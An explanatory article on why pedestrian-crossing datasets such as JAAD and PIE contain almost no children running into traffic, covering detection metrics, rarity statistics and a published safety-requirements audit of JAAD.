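# Rare but safety-critical events in pedestrian-crossing data sets: why children running into traffic are missing and how to justify the gap

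## What a pedestrian-crossing data set is and what it is used for

A pedestrian-crossing data set consists of video recorded from cars in traffic, in which human annotators have marked the people on and near the road. Developers of driver-assistance and self-driving systems use these data sets to train and test pedestrian detectors, the machine-learned components that find people in camera images and draw a bounding box around each. A detector's ability to find people depends heavily on the examples in the data set.

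A six-year-old runs out between two parked cars, ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. Engineers call this a dart-out. The car's camera records the child as soon as a head shows above a bonnet, but the images used to train its detector showed only adults walking over zebra crossings, adults waiting at the kerb and a few children holding a parent's hand. The detector may still find the child, because a running child looks much like other pedestrians, but nobody can tell from the training data whether it will. Recorded dart-outs involving children are scarce, and a developer who wants to put the detector on the road has to either close that gap or explain in writing why it is acceptable.

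### From a clip to labelled frames

Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016), in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, describe a clip from their public data set to show what labelling involves. A camera behind the windscreen, just below the rear-view mirror, films a woman crossing a car park. She steps out without looking, then turns to check for traffic, sees that the driver is slowing for her, and walks on. The clips last 5 to 15 seconds and have 30 still images, or frames, per second, so each contains 150 to 450 frames.

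Annotators then add several kinds of labels. They draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the woman and record its frame number, coordinates, width and height, with an occlusion flag that shows whether something hides part of her. Behaviour tags mark what she and the driver do and when: crossing, looking, speeding up, slowing down. Other labels give the weather, the time of day, whether the place is a designated crossing, and the pedestrian's sex and age group (child, young, adult or senior).

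Researchers can search a data set only for what its annotators recorded. The list of events that Kotseruba and colleagues published includes "moving fast" and "moving slow" but not running, so counting the children who run would mean watching the clips.

### Training, internal testing and verification

The labelled frames are the examples a model learns from. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) define the task formally in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. A training set consists of pairs (x, y), here an image and its labels, related by an unknown function f such that y = f(x). Training searches for a function h that approximates f. It does this by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far h's output is from the labels. The loss is usually summed over all examples, so ten thousand walking adults influence the parameters far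 more than three running children do.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, requires three separate data sets, only one of which is used for training. Developers use the development data to train the model and tune its settings. They use the internal test data, which they have held back from training, to compare candidate models. The verification data are used only after the developers consider a model fit for release, when people independent of the development test it. These testers look for realistic ways in which the model may fail, so they can fill the set with difficult cases. Paterson and colleagues accept that verification data need not be balanced or complete, which makes this the set best suited to dart-outs.

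The developers must not see the verification data. Suppose the set contains a girl in a red coat running out from behind a white van, and the detector misses her. Developers who know this can add red coats and white vans to the training images until the detector finds her. The detector will then pass the next test, but it may be no better at finding a boy in grey behind a bus. Hawkins and colleagues argue for secrecy because training can always produce a model that handles one particular sample, and success on that sample is no evidence about the wider class of failure.

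### What the detector puts out and how to count its misses

For every frame, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of scoring them. Software first removes duplicate boxes and those with confidence below a chosen threshold. It then compares the remaining boxes with the annotators' boxes. A pair matches if the area the two boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. A labelled pedestrian without a match is a miss, and a detector box without a match is a false positive.

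Two ratios follow. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of labelled pedestrians. False positives per image (FPPI) is the number of false boxes divided by the number of images. Lowering the confidence threshold improves the first and worsens the second, as in this invented test set of 200 images with 400 labelled pedestrians:

| Confidence threshold | Found | Missed | Miss rate | False boxes | FPPI |
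|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 280 | 120 | 30% | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 340 | 60 | 15% | 20 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 364 | 36 | 9% | 200 | 1 |

The log-average miss rate (LAMR) condenses such a table into one figure. It takes the miss rates m₁ to m₉ at nine FPPI levels, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and forms their geometric mean:

LAMR = exp[(ln m₁ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

With only the three rows above, the result would be the cube root of 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.09, or about 16%, and a lower result is better.

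An average like this can hide a failure to detect children. Suppose that 4 of the 400 pedestrians are running children. Missing all four raises the miss rate by only one percentage point, which a slight improvement in detecting walking adults would offset. The average also treats each image separately, whereas a car receives a stream of them. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, therefore add a requirement that the detector miss no object in more than one frame out of five. Isolated misses do little harm, because later software can fill them in. But misses are likely to occur in consecutive frames, because a detector that fails on an unfamiliar posture in one frame will probably fail on the next, which is nearly identical.

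Results also depend on which pedestrians are counted. Most published results refer to a "reasonable" subset of the test images, which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which this rule leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They propose a separate miss rate for clearly visible people in the foreground, meaning those within the stopping distance of a car at 30 km/h. They put that distance at 22 metres, where an adult of 1.70 m is about 190 pixels tall in their images, and use 190 pixels as the cut-off. This is an improvement, but the cut-off is too high for children. A child of 1.10 m at the same distance is only about 120 pixels tall, and would count as background until the car was within about 14 metres.

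### Detecting, predicting and driving cautiously

The detector's success or failure does not alone determine whether the car hits the child. In the system Paterson and colleagues describe, the detector passes its bounding boxes to an object database, which tracks each object and estimates where it is heading. A decision component then chooses an action, and the brakes carry it out.

Predicting what a person will do is a separate task from perceiving them. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving data sets, describes its goal as picking out the pedestrians whose intentions may bring them into the car's path. Kotseruba and colleagues collected their clips mainly to study such behaviour. They cite Google's report on its self-driving tests in 2015, in which the driver had to take over 341 times. More than a third of these cases were perception failures, and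 about a tenth involved wrong predictions or an inability to respond to reckless behaviour. The figures are too old to describe present systems, but they show that engineers can count the two kinds of failure separately.

Prediction helps little with a dart-out, since there is no movement to extrapolate until the child is in view. The car's speed matters much more. Assuming 0.4 seconds of processing time and a slippery road (a friction coefficient of 0.3), as Feifel and colleagues do, a car at 30 km/h travels 3.3 metres before it starts to brake and another 11.8 metres while braking. The child in their example was ten metres away, so even a perfect detector could only have softened the impact. At 15 km/h the same car stops in less than five metres. A car can slow down beside a row of parked vehicles before any child is visible, without needing images of children.

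According to Hawkins and colleagues, the burden of proof on the learned component may be lighter where other parts of the system provide redundancy. The developer then has to show that those parts actually provide it.

### The operational design domain and the safety case

How much a data set must cover depends on where the car will drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate, including the roads, the weather, the time of day and whether certain traffic is present. Gauerhof and colleagues use an ODD of British roads in daylight and changeable weather. To keep their example manageable, they also assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, which excludes a child crossing between parked cars.

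Excluding children who run into traffic from the operational design domain (ODD) is fair in a worked example but would be hard to defend for a real vehicle. If a developer excludes snow, the car can recognise snow and hand control back to a driver. It cannot do the same for a child who is still hidden behind a van. To exclude these children, the developer would have to exclude streets with parked cars altogether.

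Developers defend such choices in the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument breaks one large claim (this component meets its safety requirements on these roads) into smaller ones, until each is supported by evidence an outsider can inspect, such as a test result. One of the smaller claims is that the data were good enough. If the data fall short of what the developer set out to obtain, the safety case has to contain a rationale, which is a written justification for the difference.

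### Four properties of good data

The York guidance takes its definition of "good enough" from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021), which lists four properties.

- Data are relevant if they match the domain in which the system will work. Clips of Ukrainian crossings alone do not meet a requirement for the crossing types found on British roads.
- Data are complete if they cover the domain's variety, including combinations of features. A collection for city streets without a single pedestrian half hidden by a parked car is incomplete.
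- Data are accurate if measurements and labels reflect what was really there. A box that cuts off a running child's trailing leg is inaccurate.
- Data are balanced if no relevant class or feature has too few examples. A collection with 50,000 adults and 200 children is unbalanced.

Ashmore and colleagues distinguish completeness, which they judge by comparing the data with the intended domain, from balance, which they judge by the distribution within the data. Copying ten images of running children a thousand times improves the balance but adds no new child. Balance also conflicts with realism, because a representative sample of ordinary traffic contains few running children. An imbalance is easy to measure, but Ashmore and colleagues list both its effect on a model's behaviour and the means of correcting it as open problems.

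### Three different gaps

"Lacks running children" can mean that a data set has few children, few runners, or few children running into the road in the way that causes accidents. Each shortage requires different evidence and a different remedy.

Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people in six widely used data sets and found children "extremely underrepresented". They say this matters for detection, because a child appears smaller in the image than an adult at the same distance and detectors do worse on small figures, and for prediction, because children behave differently. Developers can do something about this shortage. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) presents a small collection of 2,000 images in which 1,646 of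 the 5,932 boxes mark children.

Running pedestrians of any age are rare in these data sets. Gauerhof and colleagues found none in JAAD, though it includes children. Runners also appear in fewer frames. According to *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021), the average pedestrian in JAAD stays in view for 140 frames, or nearly five seconds. A child who runs across a three-metre lane at three metres a second is in the lane for one second, or about 30 frames.

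A child who runs out from behind an obstacle in front of a moving car is rarer in the data than any one of these features alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5% of recorded pedestrians were children, 1% were running and 5% came out from behind an obstacle, and if these features were independent, one pedestrian in 40,000 would show all three. A data set of 90,000 pedestrians would contain about two, not necessarily in front of a moving car. The features are not independent, because children probably run more than adults do and a parked car hides them more easily. The true share may therefore well be higher, but it would still be tiny. The number of combinations also grows quickly with each added feature. Hawkins and colleagues give a road-sign example in which 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion produce 16,856 cases to check.

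Filming outside schools would add more children to a data set, and filming joggers would add more runners, but neither would add a child running out from behind a van in front of a moving car. A detector trained on standing children and running adults might still detect that child, but only a test could show whether it would.

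## Why ordinary driving records so few children running into the road

The best available count comes from a naturalistic driving study in Indianapolis, where a university team began in March 2012 to record a year of everyday trips with cameras in 110 volunteers' own cars. *Pedestrian Behavior Analysis Using 110-Car Naturalistic Driving Data in USA*, by Du, Yang and colleagues, covers about 15,000 hours of this video. It reports 9,097 encounters with pedestrians, and in 69 of them the only pedestrians were children. Video analysts judged 773 of the encounters to be potential conflicts between pedestrian and car, including 16 with children on their own.

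Children without an adult were therefore rare, but 23% of the encounters with them were potential conflicts, compared with 8% for a lone adult. Sixteen events in 15,000 hours is one per 940 hours of driving. Because there were so few events, the true rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from one per 580 to one per 1,640 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day would have such an encounter about every two and a half years.

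### From conflicts to dart-outs

Most of the 16 conflicts with children were probably not dart-outs, because Du and colleagues also counted a conflict when the driver gave way and let the pedestrian cross. For conflicts with crossing pedestrians of all ages, they estimated that the car would have reached the pedestrian in 3.84 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.74 seconds. A child who appears ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h leaves the driver 1.2 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one conflict in fifteen would be that short or shorter. At that rate, the 16 conflicts with children would include about one dart-out in 15,000 hours.

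The estimate is rough and may be too low. Children probably run out at short range more often than adults do. The 16 conflicts also exclude children who were with an adult, so they miss any child who bolted from a parent's side. In addition, people reviewed only the frames that software had selected. When the car was moving fast, the software combined a whole-body detector with a lower-body detector to reduce false alarms. A parked car hides the lower body of a child behind it, so the software may have discarded some cases of children running into the road.

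The calculations below assume one dart-out per 10,000 hours. That is still an assumption, but the Indianapolis data make it a plausible one.

Crash records cannot supply a better rate, because they contain only the children cars hit. The Pedestrian Safety Guide and Countermeasure Selection System's *Crash Type Definitions* have a "dart/dash" type, but it includes people who walked into the road as well as those who ran. According to Safe Kids' *Traffic-Related Pedestrian Injury Fact Sheet* (2025), motor vehicles killed 377 pedestrians under 20 in the United States in 2023 and injured another 12,911. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, which at 30 mph is 100 billion hours, or one recorded casualty per 7.5 million hours of driving. Only some of these casualties were dart-outs.

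Near-crashes are more common than crashes, and naturalistic studies collect both. The Virginia Tech dissertation *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026) analyses nearly 3,000 such events. Its abstract lists hidden pedestrians among the situations in which automated driving may do worse than expected, but gives no count of pedestrians or children. It also argues that a small set of real events can show things that simulation and contrived track tests cannot. That is a good reason to want recordings of real dart-outs, but they remain hard to get.

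### What 240 empty hours prove

Suppose a team watches n hours of video and sees no child run into the road. How common could dart-outs still be? If they occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). The highest rate that remains compatible with the empty footage, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

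By the statistical rule of three, if an event never occurs in n hours of observation, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n per hour. The clips in the JAAD data set come from about 240 hours of footage. If someone had watched all 240 hours and seen no child run into the road, the bound would be 3/240 per hour, or one per 80 hours. At that rate, someone who drives for an hour a day would meet a running child every eleven or twelve weeks. Few drivers would believe it happens that often, so the footage would rule out only implausibly high rates. To show that these events are rarer than one per 10,000 hours, the team would have to watch 30,000 hours without seeing one.

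Only hours that somebody has checked for the event count toward the bound. If annotators saw only the clips that a colleague had already selected, n is the total length of those clips, and the bound is much weaker.

| Rate | Expected number in 240 hours | Chance that 240 hours contain none | Hours needed for 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 80 hours (the upper bound) | 3 | 5% | 40,000 |
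| One per 940 hours (conflicts with unaccompanied children, Indianapolis) | 0.26 | 77% | 470,000 |
| One per 10,000 hours (assumed for dart-outs) | 0.024 | 98% | 5 million |

The Indianapolis volunteers recorded something like 28,000 hours in a year, so they would need about 180 years to reach five million.

Five hundred examples is a reasonable target. The rule of three also applies to misses. If a detector finds the child in all 500, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. With only 16 examples and no misses, it could be as high as 17%. The 500 examples also have to cover different conditions. Two sides of the road, three levels of light, three kinds of weather and four kinds of obstacle make 72 combinations, with only about seven examples each if they are evenly spread. These examples are all for testing, and training needs a separate set.

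### Where and when cars record

People drive mostly to get somewhere, and they usually spend only the first or last minute of a trip on a street where children play. Time on a motorway adds no cases of children running into the road. Du and colleagues found that places such as car parks, residential communities and school areas accounted for only 13% of pedestrian encounters, but 14% of the encounters there were potential conflicts, compared with 8% in urban traffic and 6% in rural traffic.

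School-age children are mostly indoors on weekday mornings and late in the evening, and they play outside more in summer than in winter, so a collection that records around the clock and all year spends most of its hours when few children are about. A developer could send cars through residential streets on warm afternoons, but even if that raised the rate of dart-outs tenfold, recording 500 of them would take 500,000 hours. Careful drivers would also slow down when they saw children on the pavement, and the camera would then record a child crossing well ahead of a slow car instead of a dart-out.

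### Staging and privacy

Developers can stage many rare situations with adult volunteers, who can wear a strange costume or push a sofa across a test track. But no ethics committee would approve sending a real child into the path of a moving car. The Indianapolis team needed approval from its university's review boards even to film ordinary driving. Developers therefore use simulated events and child dummies.

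Despite the ban, a film crew could, with the parents' consent, record children running across a closed street in front of a stationary car. The footage would be useful for showing children of the right size and posture, but it would not show the view from a moving car, and a child told to run may not move like one chasing a ball. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, say more generally that data on real road users can be "prohibitively expensive or intrusive" to acquire, and that the available data often contains only typical behaviour.

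Companies also remove recorded footage to protect privacy. A child in the street has not agreed to appear in a data set, and the driver does not know which parents to ask for permission. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, children merit specific protection. Even measures that companies apply to everyone can affect children more than adults. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes how Nexar, a dashcam company, blurred faces before publishing its customers' videos. To hide where customers live and work, Nexar also left out every video that began or ended within 100 metres or two minutes of the start or end of a trip. This rule is sensible, but it also discards footage of residential streets, where a child is most likely to run out.

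### The cost of labelling and the choice of clips

Even when a camera records a child running into the road, someone has to find the child in the video, which can take a lot of work. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had annotators search 423,798 images from eleven existing driving data sets for rare objects. This took eight months, with annotators spending an average of more than a minute on each image. The total was over 7,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time worker.

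An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames. At the assumed rate, 10,000 hours of video contain one dart-out. Annotators would need 600,000 hours to review that much video, even if they looked at only one frame from each second. Every team therefore uses software to filter its video first. In Indianapolis, the software reduced 1.7 billion frames to about 2 million before anyone looked at them.

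Research teams also choose clips to suit their purpose, which is often to study normal traffic. *CROWD* (2026) identifies a need for city driving data "deliberately filtered towards ordinary continuous driving", for researchers who want representative samples. A team that studies how pedestrians and drivers communicate will prefer a clip of a woman who looks up at the crossing to one of a boy who never looks. Both choices are reasonable, but they cause problems when a developer treats the collection as evidence about emergencies.

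Teams that look for unusual scenes favour some kinds over others. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, note that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used data set. They recorded for two years to collect 1,000 uncommon scenarios, mainly road closures, accidents, construction zones, darkness, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. Their list has no category for pedestrians who run into the road.

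### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng argue that rare events cause a problem of a different order from ordinary imbalance. Driving data vary in many ways at once (weather, road layout, other people's behaviour), and a dangerous event is so improbable in this high-dimensional space that most of the available data contain very little information about it. They write that the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one. Methods for correcting imbalance, such as giving rare examples more weight, usually handle less than a thousand to one.

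At each training step, the software takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on each one (the gradient), and averages the results. If one image in a million shows a running child and a batch contains 64 images, only about one step in 15,600 includes such an image, and its gradient has a weight of 1/64 in that step's average.

Liu and Feng express this as a theorem. Let p be the share of critical examples in the data, and define their rarity as r = −log₁₀ p. Assume that the ordinary examples contribute only noise, which averages out to zero, and that whether an example is critical has no bearing on how large its squared gradient is. Then

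variance of the gradient estimated from all examples ≥ 10^r × variance of the estimate that uses only the critical ones

For an event with a share p of one in 10,000, r is 4 and the variance is at least 10,000 times as large, which makes the typical error at least 100 times as large. The paper describes this growth as exponential, which is true in terms of r. But 10^r equals 1/p, so halving the share of running children doubles the variance factor.

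The first assumption is too pessimistic for a pedestrian detector, because images of walking adults help somewhat in learning to detect a running child, who also has a head, arms and legs. In Liu and Feng's own example, a model learns to steer the surrounding traffic to provoke failures in a self-driving car, and ordinary driving is close to useless for that task. For pedestrian detection, the theorem applies better to the features peculiar to a child darting out, such as the outline of a small body leaning forward and half hidden by a bonnet.

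Liu and Feng also consider whether models could manage without the missing data. People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, mostly without a child running out in front of them, and the authors hope that models that generalise better will do the same. Learner drivers have known children for years, but the internet images used to train a large model probably also include many running children, in parks and playgrounds if not in front of cars, so the hope is reasonable.

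Better generalisation would help with training much more than with testing, because testing requires examples however good the model is. Collecting them through road testing is impractical because Liu and Feng estimate that evaluating safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. They add that the problem gets worse as cars become safer, because safer cars get into fewer dangerous situations and so record fewer of them.

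### Do large fleets and data mining solve the problem?

Companies no longer depend on 110 volunteers. A thousand robotaxis that each drive twelve hours a day would cover five million hours in about fourteen months, so for the largest operators, the rarity of these events alone is no longer a good excuse for missing them.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, a robotaxi operator, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare scenes. Automatic selection reduced the logs to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the original distance. At an average speed of 20 mph, the full logs would represent about 320,000 hours of driving. At the assumed rate of one child dart-out per 10,000 hours, they would contain 32, and Waymo would need about 100 million miles to collect 500.

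This kind of search relies on labels that Waymo's own software produced when it detected and tracked other road users. If the detector misses a child, a rule that looks for pedestrians behaving unexpectedly cannot find the event. The search is therefore most likely to overlook the events on which the detector most needs training.

A better method is to save the video whenever the driver brakes hard, whatever the detector found. Nexar's dashcams do this. Liu and Feng mention a related idea from Tesla called shadow mode, in which software compares what the driver did with what the automated system would have done. If the driver brakes for a child the system missed, the software flags the clip. This is the strongest argument for fleets, although Liu and Feng point out that the literature doesn't explain how shadow mode works in practice. Some events would still be missed, such as a child getting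 across just in time without the driver noticing.

Waymo's public collection consists of 4,021 segments of 20 seconds in eleven categories. Pedestrians are one of the three largest categories, and the selection criteria include people who are hidden from view as they cross and people whose unexpected behaviour calls for an emergency response. Some of them may well be running children, but there is no category for children, so an outside researcher would have to watch the clips to find out.

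Annotators for Nexar's collection reviewed hundreds of thousands of videos, many of them triggered by hard braking, where one would expect to find dart-outs. The company published 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions but included only those that involved cars or trucks, and Moura and colleagues list pedestrians among the explicit exclusions. Researchers still use the set for experiments on predicting crashes, as in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026), but good results on it provide no evidence about crashes involving children.

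Other crash collections do include pedestrians. The survey *Large Language Models for Crash Detection in Video* (2025) reports that rear-end crashes outnumber pedestrian crashes by six to one in DAD, an early set of dashcam videos. Another survey, *Deep Learning Advances in Vision-Based Traffic Accident Anticipation* (2025), describes two collections of near-misses, Pedestrian Near-Miss and NIDB. Pedestrian Near-Miss grades the risk to each pedestrian as high, low or none, and NIDB has pedestrians as one of four classes. The survey lists over 62,000 clips and 1.3 million frames for NIDB, which would make each clip less than a second long at normal frame rates. Moura and colleagues list 6,244 clips with the same number of frames, which is far more likely. These near-miss collections are the most promising place to look for a real dart-out, but neither survey mentions the pedestrians' ages.

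*No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) says that JAAD has no labels for children, although JAAD's annotators did record age groups. The paper's researchers instead chose the 2,000-image collection with many children, which they called the only public set they knew of with labels for children, elderly people and wheelchair users. If specialists overlook an age label in one of the best-known data sets, an absence reported in the literature may only mean that nobody checked properly.

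SearchAD, compiled by Embacher and colleagues, comes closest to a catalogue of what driving data lack. It has 90 rare classes, and each of the 30 rarest appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, some in fewer than 50. The seven classes of people include firefighters, refuse collectors and pedestrians with sticks or crutches, but no class covers children or running. The nearest classes are balls, toy cars and pushchairs, which children use or travel in. Because the annotators looked only for the listed classes, they would not have recorded a running child in one of these images.

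Embacher and colleagues built the collection to test software that finds images from a written description, which could in principle take over the search for running children. The best program had a mean average precision of 14%, where 100% would mean that every relevant image ranked above every irrelevant one. For the classes of people, no program did better than 12%. When the researchers searched for vehicles with an open boot, most programs returned vehicles with large boots, open or not. Small objects were especially hard, and one program scored 14% on the largest third of the objects but 1% on the smallest. A search for a child running into the road would be hard for both reasons, because the child is small and the program would have to recognise what the child is doing.

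## The JAAD data set and the audit that found it insufficient

JAAD contains 346 clips with a total of 82,032 frames, according to York University's web page for the project, *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*. At 30 frames per second, that is 46 minutes of video, or about eight seconds per clip. The makers selected the clips from more than 240 hours of driving, keeping roughly one minute in 300.

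JAAD is small enough to check directly for a running child, without estimating how often one would appear. In 2020, Gauerhof and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York checked the data set against a list of requirements for a self-driving car and concluded that it was not sufficient.

### What JAAD was made for

Amir Rasouli, Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos made JAAD at York University in Toronto to study joint attention. In traffic, this means that a pedestrian and a driver notice each other and adjust to what the other seems to intend. In one example, a woman in a car park saw the driver slow down for her and walked on.

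Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain in *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) why they filmed their own video. Large naturalistic driving studies had already collected petabytes of it, but outsiders could not access the raw recordings, and the teams that held them were mostly looking for crashes and near-crashes. The Toronto group wanted ordinary encounters, so they fitted consumer cameras to two cars and kept clips in which people crossed or seemed about to.

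Of the 346 clips, 276 (80%) come from Kremenchuk, a city in central Ukraine. Another 55 come from Toronto, six from Hamburg, five from New York and four from Lviv. The group's first paper gives 287 for Kremenchuk, but that would bring the total to 357, so the later figure of 276 is more likely to be right.

### Counting children, crossings and movements

The annotators drew boxes around 2,786 pedestrians but gave behaviour labels to only 686 of them, 495 who cross and 191 who do not. The other 2,100 are bystanders, mostly further away. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos report in *Are They Going to Cross?* that the annotators recorded sex and age for people who were crossing or intended to cross. A search for children by age label would therefore cover about a quarter of the pedestrians.

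In *The Role of Context in Understanding and Predicting Pedestrian Behavior*, Rasouli (2020) studied how pedestrians communicate with drivers, using 565 people from JAAD and 211 from similar footage. Of these 776 people, 656 were adults, 109 were over 65 and 11 (1.4%) were children. Some of the 11 may come from the additional footage. Rasouli included only people whose whole crossing or near-crossing was visible, so he may have left out a few more children.

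None of the 11 children signalled to a driver, by gesture or by stepping forward, compared with 22% of the adults. Even if children signalled as often as adults, there would be about a one in fifteen chance that none in a group of 11 did. Rasouli warns that the result is not conclusive because adults dominate the sample. JAAD has too few children even for the kind of question researchers built it to study.

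The best published figures on crossing types are the frame counts that Rasouli and colleagues give for their training images, which make up a little over half of the data. A frame can appear in several rows.

| Visible in the frame | Training frames | Equivalent in average clips |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | 20,754 | 88 |
| Pedestrian crossing sign | 12,817 | 54 |
| Car park | 6,576 | 28 |
| Traffic light | 3,372 | 14 |
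| Stop sign | 1,862 | 8 |

Zebra crossings are common in JAAD and signals are rare. Many clips have neither, and show people crossing an ordinary stretch of road.

*Agreeing to Cross* sorts the movements of 654 pedestrians into nine patterns. Of these pedestrians, 245 are already crossing when they first appear in the clip, 261 stand or walk before crossing, and 148 might cross but are not shown doing so. Rasouli and colleagues also counted pedestrians' reactions to traffic: 71 stopped, 29 cleared the car's path, 24 slowed down and 14 sped up. Those 14 are the closest to running in the published counts, and they sped up because they had noticed the car.

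In the same paper's analysis, nobody crossed without looking when the car was less than two seconds away. A child who appears ten metres ahead of a car at 30 km/h is 1.2 seconds away and has usually not looked, but the result does not rule out such dart-outs in JAAD. Rasouli and colleagues excluded 152 pedestrians who paid no attention to the traffic and were already crossing when the camera first caught them, because the start of the crossing was missing. A child running out from behind a van would fall into this group.

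It would take about 20 minutes to watch these 152 pedestrians and check whether any of them is a dart-out. Very probably none is, because Gauerhof and colleagues report that they found no running pedestrians in the data. But the statistic alone could not have shown this, and a developer who quoted it in a safety case would be relying on an analysis that excluded the relevant cases.

### PIE and later crossing data sets

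The Toronto group next collected PIE, short for Pedestrian Intention Estimation. *PIE*, by Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, describes more than six hours of footage from downtown Toronto with 1,842 labelled pedestrians. A sensor recorded the car's speed for every frame, whereas JAAD gives speed only as tags such as "moving slow".

PIE also labels what pedestrians intended, as judged by other people. The researchers showed short clips to more than 700 people and asked whether the pedestrian marked with an arrow wanted to cross. Viewers' answers agreed closely. They failed to recognise the intention of only two of the more than 500 pedestrians who went on to cross in front of the car. This is encouraging for ordinary crossings, where viewers had about three seconds of behaviour to judge, but not for dart-outs.

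As a source of training images for the car in the audit, PIE would be better than JAAD in one way and worse in others. The average pedestrian stays in view for 401 frames, or 13 seconds, compared with 140 frames in JAAD, so PIE should have more views of distant people. However, it covers only one city, in daylight and in sunny or overcast weather. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* also shows a PIE scene in which the two crossing pedestrians have no labels. PIE has only six hours of continuous driving, so at the rate assumed earlier, one dart-out in 10,000 hours, the chance that it contains one is about 1 in 1,700.

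Later data sets mainly added places, people and camera angles. *WatchPed* (2022) describes TITAN, which has ten hours of video and 8,592 pedestrians from Tokyo. *GLANCE-LT* (2026) describes STIP, recorded with three cameras at busy intersections in eight cities in California and Michigan, and Urban-PIP, which also uses several cameras. A side camera might show a child on the pavement a little earlier, but children don't usually run out between parked cars at busy intersections.

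None of these has replaced the older data sets. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) still calls JAAD and PIE the most popular data sets for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, so the gaps in JAAD's 46 minutes of video from the 2010s still matter.

### From one sentence to seventeen requirements

Gauerhof and colleagues begin with a rule for the whole vehicle ("Ego"): "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." The rule would apply to any self-driving car, with or without machine learning. They derive the data requirements, numbered RQ1 to RQ17, from this rule in two steps.

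They first work out what the rule requires of the object-detection component. When Ego is 50 metres from the crossing, the component has to identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it (RQ1). Two sub-requirements limit it to one missed frame in five and an error of 50 centimetres in the pedestrian's position. It has to meet these requirements in every situation within the operational design domain (RQ2), which here means British roads in daylight and changeable weather, and keep working through defined failures of other parts (RQ3).

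The next step is to derive fourteen requirements for the data, RQ4 to RQ17, grouped under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For example, to check that a detector places people within 50 centimetres of their true position, a tester compares its boxes with the ones annotators drew around pedestrians. If an annotator has cut off an arm, a detector could pass this check even though its real error exceeds the limit. Every box must therefore include the whole pedestrian (RQ14). Annotators could satisfy that with enormous boxes, which would make free road look occupied, so no box may be more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension (RQ15).

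Ego must cope with every situation in its domain, so the data must include a sufficient range of pedestrians (RQ10). Gauerhof and colleagues explain that this means a range of ages, sizes, group sizes, poses and gaits. Running pedestrians are therefore required indirectly, as one of the gaits. If the data have no runners, a safety engineer can trace the gap back through these requirements to the danger that the car might not stop for somebody running over the crossing.

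Their verdicts on JAAD come to this:

| Requirement | What the data must have | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| RQ4–5 | Road images from a vehicle, with British crossing types | Not met: no British footage, no pelican crossings |
| RQ6 | The kinds of pedestrian who use British crossings | Not met: no people with disabilities, little ethnic variety, no umbrellas or waterproofs |
| RQ7 | An image format like that of Ego's camera | Met |
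| RQ8 | A camera position like Ego's | Met |
| RQ9–10 | A sufficient range of environments and pedestrians | Lacking: no fog, no change in the sun's position, no runners |
| RQ11 | Distances up to the one at which Ego must decide | Not met: most pedestrians are much nearer than 50 m |
| RQ12 | A sufficient range of occlusion | Some examples, could be increased |
| RQ13 | Effects of system failures | Not met: no examples |
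| RQ14–16 | Correct boxes and labels | Not shown: little information on how annotators checked them |
| RQ17 | Comparable numbers for each relevant class | Not shown: users have no control over the numbers |

A pelican crossing is a British crossing with traffic lights that pedestrians operate with a button. Only the two camera requirements received a clear pass. RQ4 would presumably also have passed on its own, since every JAAD clip shows the view from a car, but Gauerhof and colleagues judged it together with RQ5.

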